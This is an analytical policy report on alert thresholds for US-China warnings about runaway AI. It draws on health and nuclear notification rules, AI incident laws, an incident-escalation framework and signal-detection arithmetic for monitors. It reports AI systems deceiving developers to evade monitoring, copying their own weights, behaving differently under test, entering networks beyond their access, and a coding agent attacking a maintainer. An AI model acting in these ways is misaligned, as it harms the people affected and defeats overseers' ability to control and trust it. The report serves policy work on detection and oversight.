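# False alarms and alert thresholds in cross-border warnings about runaway AI systems

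## Cross-border warnings about AI incidents and what exists today

A cross-border warning about an AI incident is a message from one government telling another that an AI system has done, or may be about to do, something serious that its operators did not intend. Governments have sent each other similar warnings about nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks for decades, but the practice barely exists for AI. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for such warnings but had published no rules for using it by late November.

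The gravest event such a warning could report is loss of control, or runaway AI in everyday speech, in which the people responsible for a system can no longer reliably constrain or stop what it does. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), defines it as a situation where "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potential, an event can count as a loss of control before it does any damage. The word "adequately" is harder to apply, since two engineers reading the same logs could disagree about whether a model that ignored a stop command for ten minutes was still under adequate oversight. The RAND team also found no consensus on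 which warning signs are the best ones.

A notification is a message from a government or company about an actual or suspected incident. The alert threshold is the strength of evidence, or the severity, at which the sender must send a notification. A false alarm is a warning about an event that turns out not to be happening. A miss is a real event for which nobody sent a warning in time.

### Notifying, declaring an emergency and acting

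Notifying another government of an AI incident commits the sender to very little. An official in Washington might, for example, call Beijing to report that a laboratory has lost track of a model. Declaring an emergency is a separate legal or political step, usually taken by a minister or head of government, that unlocks special powers and money. Acting on the incident, such as by disconnecting a data centre or putting military units on alert, is a third step. Discussions of AI hotlines tend to conflate the three, even though a plausible suspicion is enough to justify a phone call, while shutting down a company's servers requires much stronger evidence.

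If the receiving government treats every call as a declaration of emergency, the sender has the most to lose. Its officials will learn to wait until they are certain, and the threshold for a call will rise towards the threshold for drastic action. Declaring an emergency is also the step with the least agreement. Somani and colleagues found that AI companies' safety frameworks take no consistent approach to escalation (moving a warning to a higher alert level or a more senior decision-maker), and that no clear thresholds exist for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Two governments can agree on when to call each other without first agreeing on when to declare an emergency, which is a good reason to keep an early agreement narrow.

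A government that warns too readily may panic its counterpart, which may then take networks offline or start looking for an attack it assumes the warning is meant to hide. If the first few warnings come to nothing, the duty officer who receives the next one may instead give it low priority. This weaker response to repeated false alarms is usually called the cry-wolf effect.

A warning can come too late to be useful. Somani and colleagues point out that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If a government gives no warning, an accident can also look like an attack. Suppose an American company's model accidentally breaks into Chinese networks. If Washington says nothing, Beijing sees only an intrusion from American servers. A text from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that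 governments could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. One of the Chinese experts whose views the newsletter aisafetychina collected makes the same point about malfunctioning AI systems. She considers a sweeping US-China framework unrealistic and would start with narrow matters such as communication about incidents.

Lowering the alert threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both. Where to set the threshold depends on how much harm each error does, which depends heavily on how the receiver responds to the warning. If the receiver treats it only as a notification, a false alarm leads to an awkward follow-up call and some lost credibility, while a miss could lose hours that can't be recovered. This favors a low threshold for the first call, but the case for it weakens each time the receiver overreacts.

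### The US-China arrangement of 2026

US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

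The second attempt began when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. The agreement included nothing about incidents. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said at the time that the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and he thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks. Meetings did not begin in that time, and Quartz (2026) reported in July that the two sides had yet to decide who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical engagement rather than political talks.

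The US proposal for an incident channel became public on 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. At a meeting in Manhattan with Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent described this as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty, and that Greer kept export controls on AI chips out of the discussion. Beijing gave no public answer that weekend. Its readout listed AI among the subjects discussed but did not mention the proposal.

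*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a post dated 25 September, reported that the US-China summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, at the end of Xi's visit, the White House released a fact sheet announcing one, and the Chinese government published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the AI passages from both documents. Each passage contains only two commitments: a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

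The same summit produced a separate military track. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The militaries' working group on crisis communication then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). A runaway system that broke into foreign networks could concern both tracks, and a message sent on one would have to reach the other's staff.

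Bessent gave the fullest American account on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a syndicated report of the speech, adds that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to impose new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shi and Liu's (2026) account of the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China*, the two countries were still "currently establishing" the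 dialogue.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview he called the American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. Neither account mentions the incident channel. The military understanding is no more detailed than the September one, since neither side had explained how it would work as of 28 November, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans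 in charge of military AI* (2026). The leaders are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the public documents leave open

The most basic gap is the lack of an agreed definition of an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out the day after the agreement that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what kind of notice each side would give. The American proposal of 20 September included a test of whether the incident was a national security event, but the passages published after the summit do not repeat it. The test would have been weak anyway, because each government decides for itself what threatens its security, usually after the damage is visible. Domestic laws that require companies to report incidents do not fill the gap, since each has its own definitions.

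Bessent's later wording slightly narrows which incidents a warning would cover, perhaps unintentionally. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports him as saying that either government should be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models. Read literally, this excludes cases where American analysts spot a Chinese model misbehaving before anyone in China does. It is also unclear whose model it is when a criminal group in a third country downloads and alters a freely available one.

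The two governments use different terms for the technology. The White House text refers to "SI incidents", for "super intelligence", a term Trump adopted because he dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". According to the White House, both leaders agreed on the American term, though the Chinese statement does not use it. The difference is probably only one of label, since the administration applies "super intelligence" to the technology as a whole. Researchers, however, normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people. An official looking for a reason not to report could argue that an ordinary model's failure falls outside an agreement about super intelligence, an argument that a one-sentence definition would rule out.

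Public materials also do not specify who would staff the channel, as EconoTimes noted. Past talks suggest more than one candidate on each side. In 2024 the White House National Security Council and the State Department led for the United States, while China's foreign ministry led for Beijing with support from science, planning, internet and industry agencies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that the Americans treated those talks as specialised risk management, while the Chinese treated them as one pillar of a steadier relationship. Finance and trade officials negotiated in September 2026, but that does not mean their ministries should serve as the contact point, the office in each country that sends and receives notifications at any hour.

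The third gap is what happens after an alert. The receiving government might owe an acknowledgement, answers to questions, help with an investigation, or nothing at all. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack both shared criteria for when to give notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack. A sender who cannot predict the response has reason to hesitate, which leads to missed warnings.

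The agreement still has value, because a channel has to exist before anyone can write rules for it. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren argue for building one before a crisis requires it. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the U.S. and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea. They conclude from such precedents that the United States and China can sustain a risk dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides see some value in attending. The September agreement is narrow, but it is less clear whether its meetings will be regular. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for that month's exchange.

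### Older warning systems and where AI differs

Nuclear, disease and financial warnings are the natural precedents, because people in each field have had to decide on incomplete evidence whether to raise an alarm that would do harm if wrong. Officers watching for missiles had minutes to judge whether a sensor reading meant an attack by a rival government. Health ministries must notify the World Health Organization of certain events before anyone is sure how bad they are, even though their countries may lose trade and travel as a result. Economists have data on enough past banking and currency crises to calculate how many a given threshold would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

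AI differs from all three in who holds the evidence. States run their own radars, and they can usually learn of an outbreak through hospitals and public laboratories. The first signs of a loss of control will more likely be in a private company's logs. Somani and colleagues found that detection relies on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently in tests than in use. Before a government can warn another, it must therefore hear from a firm that may have commercial and legal reasons to wait. If a model has been openly released, there may be no firm monitoring it.

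Software can also copy itself, unlike a reactor, which has a fixed location, or a missile, which follows a trajectory. Disease is the closest of the three comparisons because pathogens spread too, but a pathogen needs hosts and usually takes days. A model that can replicate needs a network connection and a computer able to run it, possibly a rented one in a third country. The RAND team counts autonomous replication among the warning signs that researchers have already identified in advanced models. Replication complicates ending an alarm as much as starting one. Shutting down one copy does not prove that no other is running, so officials will struggle to justify an all-clear, the message that withdraws or lowers an earlier warning.

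There are also too few past cases to calculate a threshold. The calculation requires a base rate, the share of examined events that turn out to be real, and nobody has a usable figure for loss of control. The public record consists of lesser incidents, such as the OpenAI model that entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026. Whoever writes the first rules for the US-China channel will have to choose a threshold largely by judgement and revise it as cases come in.

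## Deciding which events must be reported

Two governments must agree which events to warn each other about before they can discuss how strong the evidence must be. Health officials have the most developed method. Under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, a state must always report a few named diseases to the World Health Organization (WHO) and must assess other events using a set of questions. The 1986 nuclear accident treaty instead defines reportable events in one broad sentence. The AI laws passed since 2024 name particular kinds of incident, but most require companies to report only after someone has been harmed.

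### The disease list and the four questions

WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) gives the current wording of the Regulations, including the changes adopted that year. According to WHO's overview page, *International Health Regulations*, the amended text took effect on 19 September 2025 and covered 182 of the 196 parties by April 2026.

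An officer deciding whether to report an event works through a flowchart in Annex 2. A single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza goes straight to WHO, even without evidence that the disease is spreading or has killed anyone. For cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, Ebola and several others, the officer must answer the flowchart's questions but need not report every case. The same applies to any other event of potential international concern, including one of unknown cause. The 2024 amendments added the example of clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or novel cause, which resembles the start of Covid-19.

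The officer then answers four questions:

1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is it likely enough to spread to other countries to count as a significant risk?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

The state must notify if the answer to any two of the questions is yes. The threshold for each yes is fairly low. An event can count as serious even if few or no people have fallen ill, or because the country needs outside help to investigate it. Enquiries from foreign officials or the international press are enough to answer yes to the question about restrictions. An odd cluster of cases that foreign journalists have asked about is therefore reportable even if nobody is very ill. If fewer than two answers are yes, the state does not notify for the time being, and the officer reassesses the event when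 more information arrives.

National authorities have 48 hours to assess reports of urgent events and 24 hours to notify WHO. These periods are consecutive, as the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* explains, so the total is 72 hours. The time from detection to notification can be longer, although the 72 hours are sometimes described as starting at detection. Local health workers must pass information upwards immediately, but the Regulations set no number of hours for that step, and a clinic may take weeks to realise that it is seeing something new. An AI agreement could easily repeat this gap by setting a strict deadline for ministries and none for the companies that see the evidence first.

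Governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a health risk outside their borders through imported or exported cases or contaminated goods. The US-China channel has no published rule like this.

Article 8 provides for consultation when an officer has too little information to answer the four questions. The state should then keep WHO advised and discuss what health measures to take, and it can ask for help in assessing the evidence. Until the 2024 amendments, the text said only that a state "may" do this. WHO cannot make what it learns from a consultation or a formal notification generally available to other countries unless certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread.

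The United States and China have no neutral body to consult, so either country would send a tentative message straight to its rival. They could still agree on a separate label for such messages, such as "consultation". A duty officer in Beijing who received one would then know that the Americans were not yet claiming that anything had happened.

### Whether officers agree on the answers

Different offices may interpret a rule differently if it leaves words such as "serious" and "significant" undefined. Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues tested this in *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), using ten short descriptions of invented events. They invited all 193 national offices for which WHO had an email address, and 142 answered between November 2009 and January 2010. For each event, the officers answered the four questions and then decided whether their state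 should notify WHO. Seven outside experts did the same exercise, and the team counted an answer as correct if at least five of the seven gave it.

The experts thought five of the ten events called for notification and four did not. They could not agree on the tenth, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The median office correctly reported four of the five, but also reported two of the four that the experts would have left out. The offices split almost evenly on those four events.

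The officers mostly agreed when common sense was enough to decide a case, such as drinking water heavily contaminated by arsenic, but agreed much less when the answer depended on a vague term. They split almost evenly on ten of the individual questions, five of which concerned the risk of international spread. Some officers treated a dangerous pathogen as sufficient reason to answer yes, while the examples in Annex 2 give more weight to circumstances such as a patient's recent travel.

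The officers did not always follow the two-yes rule either. About 64% of offices broke it at least once, more often by holding back an event with two yeses than by reporting one without them. Their judgement seems to have helped, because the median office would have reported three of the four unwanted events instead of two if it had applied the rule mechanically, without catching significantly more of the serious ones. This is some reason not to make an AI trigger fully automatic.

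The survey measured what officers thought their state should do, in a setting where over-reporting had no consequences and ministers applied no pressure. Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues (2012), in *Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases*, used real events instead. One investigator applied Annex 2 to 175 past cases of emerging disease, relying only on what people knew at the time. Three experts then judged with hindsight which of the cases had been of international concern.

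Annex 2 would have triggered reports on 44 of the 46 events that mattered and 80 of the 129 that did not, a false alarm rate (the share of harmless events that trigger a warning) of 62%. Nearly two thirds of the 124 reports would have been false alarms. The investigator's answers matched the experts' hindsight only half the time on seriousness, 58% of the time on unusualness, 81% on international spread, and 96% on travel and trade restrictions. Real officers would probably do somewhat better, because they would dismiss the least alarming events before opening the flowchart.

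Both teams considered this many false alarms acceptable as long as states send few notifications, and states do send few. By December 2011, more than four years after the Regulations took effect, WHO's secure website carried 24 events reported by the United States, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*. Half concerned influenza, and the rest included contaminated heparin and an oil spill. In a 2021 survey of the national offices, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, 13% of respondents had never notified WHO of a potential emergency. Only 5% said they had ever decided against notifying, and one gave the reason as "maybe fear of its impact". Officials have little incentive to admit to this, so the true share may be higher.

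An AI channel would probably start with even fewer messages, so its first rules can be broad. The disease studies also show that each vague term needs worked examples, and that officers from both countries should assess the same invented cases before the rules take effect, because disagreements do much less harm when found in a survey than in an emergency.

### Chernobyl and a trigger with no number

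The nuclear rule followed the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about the Chernobyl accident. Explosions struck the power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, on the night of 25 to 26 April 1986, and Moscow announced nothing for two days. At around 10 a.m. on 28 April, Sweden's radiation protection institute learned of raised radiation levels at the Forsmark nuclear plant, where monitors at the gate had sounded as employees left. This chronology comes from the institute's own account, the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Chernobyl its impact on Sweden* (1986).

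Swedish experts studied the winds of the previous 72 hours and concluded that the radiation came from the Soviet Union. Soviet nuclear officials replied that they knew of no incident, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*. Moscow confirmed the explosions that evening, according to *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident*, from Sweden's geological survey (SGU).

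Five months later governments adopted a treaty in Vienna, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It entered into force the following month and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. A state must give notice if an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

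That phrase has no dose, quantity or distance attached to it. The deadline is not numerical either, since the state must notify "forthwith" and supply details "promptly". But the drafters made clear that a state cannot wait for proof of harm, because a likely release with a possible effect abroad is enough to require notification. The first details can be rough, because the state owes only the data it has at the time, including an "assumed" cause if it has not established the real one.

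Two further provisions would carry over well to AI. The duty covers accidents at facilities run by companies under a state's jurisdiction, so a government cannot excuse its silence by saying the reactor was private. The state may also notify affected countries directly instead of through the International Atomic Energy Agency, which suits two governments that have no agency to act as an intermediary. States may report lesser accidents voluntarily.

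The weakness of the broad nuclear wording is that the notifying state judges for itself whether a release matters abroad. That is tolerable for radiation because neighbours have their own instruments, and after Forsmark every government knows that it may be found out. A runaway model leaves no comparable trace. Chinese defenders might detect an intrusion without being able to tell that it came from an American model and not from an American official. If governments copied the wording into an AI agreement unchanged, they could therefore stay silent more easily than they can about radiation.

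### What the AI laws wait for

Domestic reporting rules determine what a government will know in time to pass on. The main ones are the European Union's AI Act, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All require or commit companies to report to domestic authorities, but none was written to warn foreign governments.

The EU Act defines a serious incident as one that causes any of four outcomes: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), which examined the rules as of April 2026, points out that all four require harm to have occurred, with a partial exception for fundamental rights.

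California's law works similarly in most cases. As Gomez and colleagues read it, the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Loss of control over a model likewise counts only if it kills or injures someone. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Developers must report this even before any harm occurs, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Gomez and colleagues consider this the only reporting trigger in current frameworks that doesn't require confirmed harm. The EU Code arguably contains another, because it sets a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying out its own weights.

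| Rule | What sets off the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | One of four diseases, or two yeses to four questions | 48 hours to assess urgent reports, then 24 hours to notify |
| 1986 Convention | A release that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Four kinds of harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
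| EU Code of Practice | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other harms |
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control that causes injury; catastrophic harm; deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents, on terms close to California's | 72 hours |

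The AI deadlines are those in the texts as adopted or signed, but legislators have kept reopening them. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and it was due to take effect in January 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. An international agreement built around these laws would need to reflect the versions in force when it is drafted.

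Suppose that an American laboratory discovers on 1 March that one of its models has escaped and is moving through Chinese networks. Nobody has been hurt. If the model did not deceive its developer, SB 53 requires no report. If it did, and nobody's life is in imminent danger, the company has until 16 March to tell a state emergency office in California, which would still have to inform Washington. A federal promise to call Beijing within 24 hours would then help little, because the 24 hours could start two weeks late. If the two countries set a fast deadline for warning each other, they would need to set an equally fast one for companies to report to their governments.

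### A framework tested on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues also designed their own method for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. They started from 27 possible considerations in AI rules and in health, finance, cybersecurity and other fields, and kept eight. An assessor applies them in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
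3. Did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with others, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
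7. Will permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

The three possible results are "escalate", which means that governments need to coordinate; "alert", which means that they should share information or offer support; and "discard", which means that no international response is needed. A yes to the third question leads to escalation at once, like a case of smallpox under Annex 2. Severe harm combined with a need for cross-border containment also leads to escalation. Near misses, and cross-border incidents with less severe harm, lead to an alert.

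In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado (2026) consider the case for acting before harm strongest when time is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. They apply this to stolen model weights. The developer who notices the theft is unlikely to see what the thieves do next, so a rule that requires a report only after harm occurs would depend on information the developer probably does not have.

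The team dropped intent from its considerations. Assessors can rarely establish intent in the first hours, and the disease rules apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. An AI agreement would benefit from leaving it out too, because a government could then report an intrusion without first deciding whether it was an accident or an attack.

The team ran ten incidents through the questions. Five came out as "escalate":

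- Chinese-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against critical infrastructure in several countries.
- Users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.
- Chatbot users suffered psychological harm. OpenAI had disclosed that roughly 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.
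- Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news.
- A linked network of websites seeded chatbots' training data with Kremlin-aligned claims.

Two events produced alerts. In one, researchers took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens. In the other, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution.

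The three discarded cases were an alleged ricin plot in India in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI, Israel's reported use of AI to select military targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting.

The coding agent is the most informative of the ten cases for runaway AI, and the only one the team classified as loss of control. It led to an alert rather than the immediate escalation that loss of developer control is supposed to trigger. Nobody had identified the agent's operator, so it may have been impossible to tell whether someone had lost control of it or had told it to attack. First reports of a real escape will often be just as unclear.

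A related problem is that the ricin plot was discarded because AI's role in it was unconfirmed. Under the health rules, an officer would have left the file open and could have consulted WHO. A framework for suspected incidents needs an option between issuing an alert and discarding the case.

Through the exercise, the team identified four design faults in existing rules. One is that they don't require reporting until harm is confirmed. Another is that they treat each incident separately, so thousands of small harms with a common cause may never reach a threshold. EU rules for financial firms, under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, avoid this by requiring firms to add up computer incidents that share a root cause.

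Some thresholds are also hard to apply. A company engineer cannot easily tell whether an incident infringed fundamental-rights law. SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic harm (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage) are clear enough but exclude a great deal of smaller harm. The financial rules set moderate thresholds on several measures, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours.

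The last fault is that the laws are written for events with a beginning and an end, while some harms are continuous. The team suggests monitoring the normal level of these harms and escalating when it changes abruptly. That is sensible for chatbots' effects on mental health, but it matters less for an emergency channel, and including such harms would fill the channel with routine statistics.

The exercise covered only ten incidents, and the same team designed the framework, chose the cases, classified them and judged whether the classifications were right. Its results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often the framework would miss a real emergency or raise a false alarm. The team acknowledges that other assessors might decide differently and recommends exercises with outside participants. In the disease survey, trained officers with a shorter questionnaire split almost evenly on several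 events, so a second team would be unlikely to reproduce all ten results.

The results are also inconsistent. The paper attributes the escalation of the deepfake and psychological-harm cases to their combined severity reaching level 4. Yet it also reports that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm on the quantified scale, and that the framework cannot add up scores across categories. The escalations seem to rest more on the team's sense that the harm was severe than on the written rule. The general ideas of immediate triggers and grouped incidents have good precedents in other fields and are better supported than this particular set of gates.

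### A trigger list for AI

A first US-China list could take its structure from Annex 2 and its refusal to wait for harm from the nuclear treaty. Each government would notify the other, with no further questions, of any of these events involving a model developed or run in its territory:

1. A model is running on computers from which its operator cannot remove it.
2. A model has entered networks in the other country without a person instructing it to.
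3. The weights of one of the most capable models have left the developer's control, through theft or because the model copied them.
4. A model in ordinary use has deceived its developer to defeat monitoring or shutdown.

For any other suspected incident, an officer would answer four questions, and two yeses would require a notification:

1. Could the incident cause serious harm, even if it has not done so yet?
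2. Is the model behaving in a way that its developer did not expect and cannot explain?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will affect systems in the other country?
4. Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate act?

The last question replaces the one about travel and trade because misreading is the foreign reaction that matters most here. A yes to any one question would allow a consultation message. The health deadlines are a reasonable starting point, as long as companies have to report at least as quickly. The limit would be 24 hours for reporting events on the list and 48 hours for assessing any others.

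The case of the OpenAI model that entered the Australian Medicare statistics service shows how the questions would work. If the service had been Chinese, the second event on the list would have covered the incident, assuming nobody told the model to go there. Even without the list, the answer to two of the questions would be yes without proof of harm, because the incident reached another country and that country's government could have taken it for an attack.

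Stolen weights are the most disputed item. Gomez and colleagues would escalate a theft immediately, whereas California requires a report only after it causes harm. Washington would be reluctant to tell Beijing that a leading model had been stolen when Chinese hackers might be the chief suspects, and a notice would confirm to the thieves that they had taken the right files. An agreement may have to begin with models that copy themselves and leave ordinary theft to law enforcement and intelligence agencies.

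California's SB 53 sets a precedent for reporting a model that deceives its developer, but the deception may be confined to one company's servers and end within minutes. If such deception turns out to be common, it should be judged by the four questions instead. Loss of control is a less settled category than it seems, because SB 53 counts it only after it has caused an injury.

The list omits help with biological or chemical weapons because a person who misuses an obedient model has not lost control of it. Gomez and colleagues do include such help among their immediate triggers, and Bessent's wish to keep powerful models away from non-state actors is a reason to add it. Near misses are also contentious because, according to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework yet requires anyone to report them. It would be easier to start by including them in consultation messages. Neither government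 is likely to accept a duty to report on its military systems, but an escaped military model could do the same damage in foreign networks as a commercial one. The exclusion for military systems should therefore end once a model has left the systems its operators control.

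## Working out how likely an alarm must be before it is sent

An officer who knows which kinds of event to report must still decide how sure to be that one has happened before sending an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the alarm is real, and a simple decision rule gives the probability above which sending it does more good than harm.

### Why moving the threshold does not improve the detector

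Suppose a monitoring program gives every odd event on a company's servers a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Real escapes tend to score high and harmless glitches low, but the scores overlap. A badly written software update and a model copying its own weights might both score 60. Wherever the company sets its alert threshold, it will probably miss some real escapes and flag some harmless glitches.

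Signal detection theory separates the quality of a detector from the choice of threshold. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the difference with mammograms. A radiologist who orders more tests whenever the chance of cancer exceeds 5% might find 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. With a threshold of 2%, the same radiologist, no better at reading the images, might find 95 cancers but alarm 50 healthy women. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, compares intelligence analysts to physicians because both make quick judgements from partial and sometimes conflicting information.

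Researchers measure a detector's accuracy by plotting the share of real events it catches against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under this curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Changing the threshold only moves the detector along its curve, while better evidence raises the whole curve. In one experiment by Swets and others, general radiologists received a checklist of image features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false alarm rate of 20%, they found 80 of 100 cancers with these aids and 67 without them. They could instead have kept finding 67 and cut the false alarm rate to 8%.

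### How many alarms are real

Suppose a company screens 100,000 odd events, of which one in 1,000 is real. Its monitor catches 95% of the real events and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 real events and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 22, or 4.5%, is real.

Bayes' rule gives the same result directly. If b is the base rate, d the share of real events that the monitor catches and f its false alarm rate, the probability that a flagged event is real is:

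(b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The monitor's false alarm rate is 2%, but its false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that are false, is over 95%. People who confuse the two figures will trust the monitor far too much.

The false alarm rate also limits how much it helps to catch more real events. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached this conclusion about systems that look for computer break-ins. In the example above, catching every real event would raise the share of flags that are real only from 4.5% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% instead would raise that share to 32%.

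Current detectors for AI agents have the same problem. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested programs that read the record of an agent's actions to detect whether an outsider has taken over the agent with planted instructions. One of them ranked a hijacked session above an innocent one about 88% of the time. If hijacks made up 2% of sessions, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. A company would search for runaway agents in much the same records, though a hijacked agent is not necessarily a runaway one.

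This weakness tends not to show up in published tests because they contain so many attacks. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the mixed test sets. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that at least 97% of its detector's flags were correct, but 87% of the runs it examined had failed. It acknowledges that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates.

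A much larger share of the disease questionnaire's reports would also be false alarms if real emergencies were rarer than in its test, where they made up one in four of the past events. If only one event in 1,000 were a real emergency, about one report in 650 would be justified.

### What a second check adds

Now suppose that engineers review every flagged event using evidence the monitor did not have, such as a cloud provider's network records. They confirm 90% of the real events and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. That leaves about 85 real events and 100 harmless ones, so about 46% of the alarms that pass both checks are real.

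The review also dismisses some real events, which reduces the share of real events detected from 95% to 85.5%. A government that waits for both checks before giving any warning would miss nearly three times as many real events as one that acts on the monitor alone.

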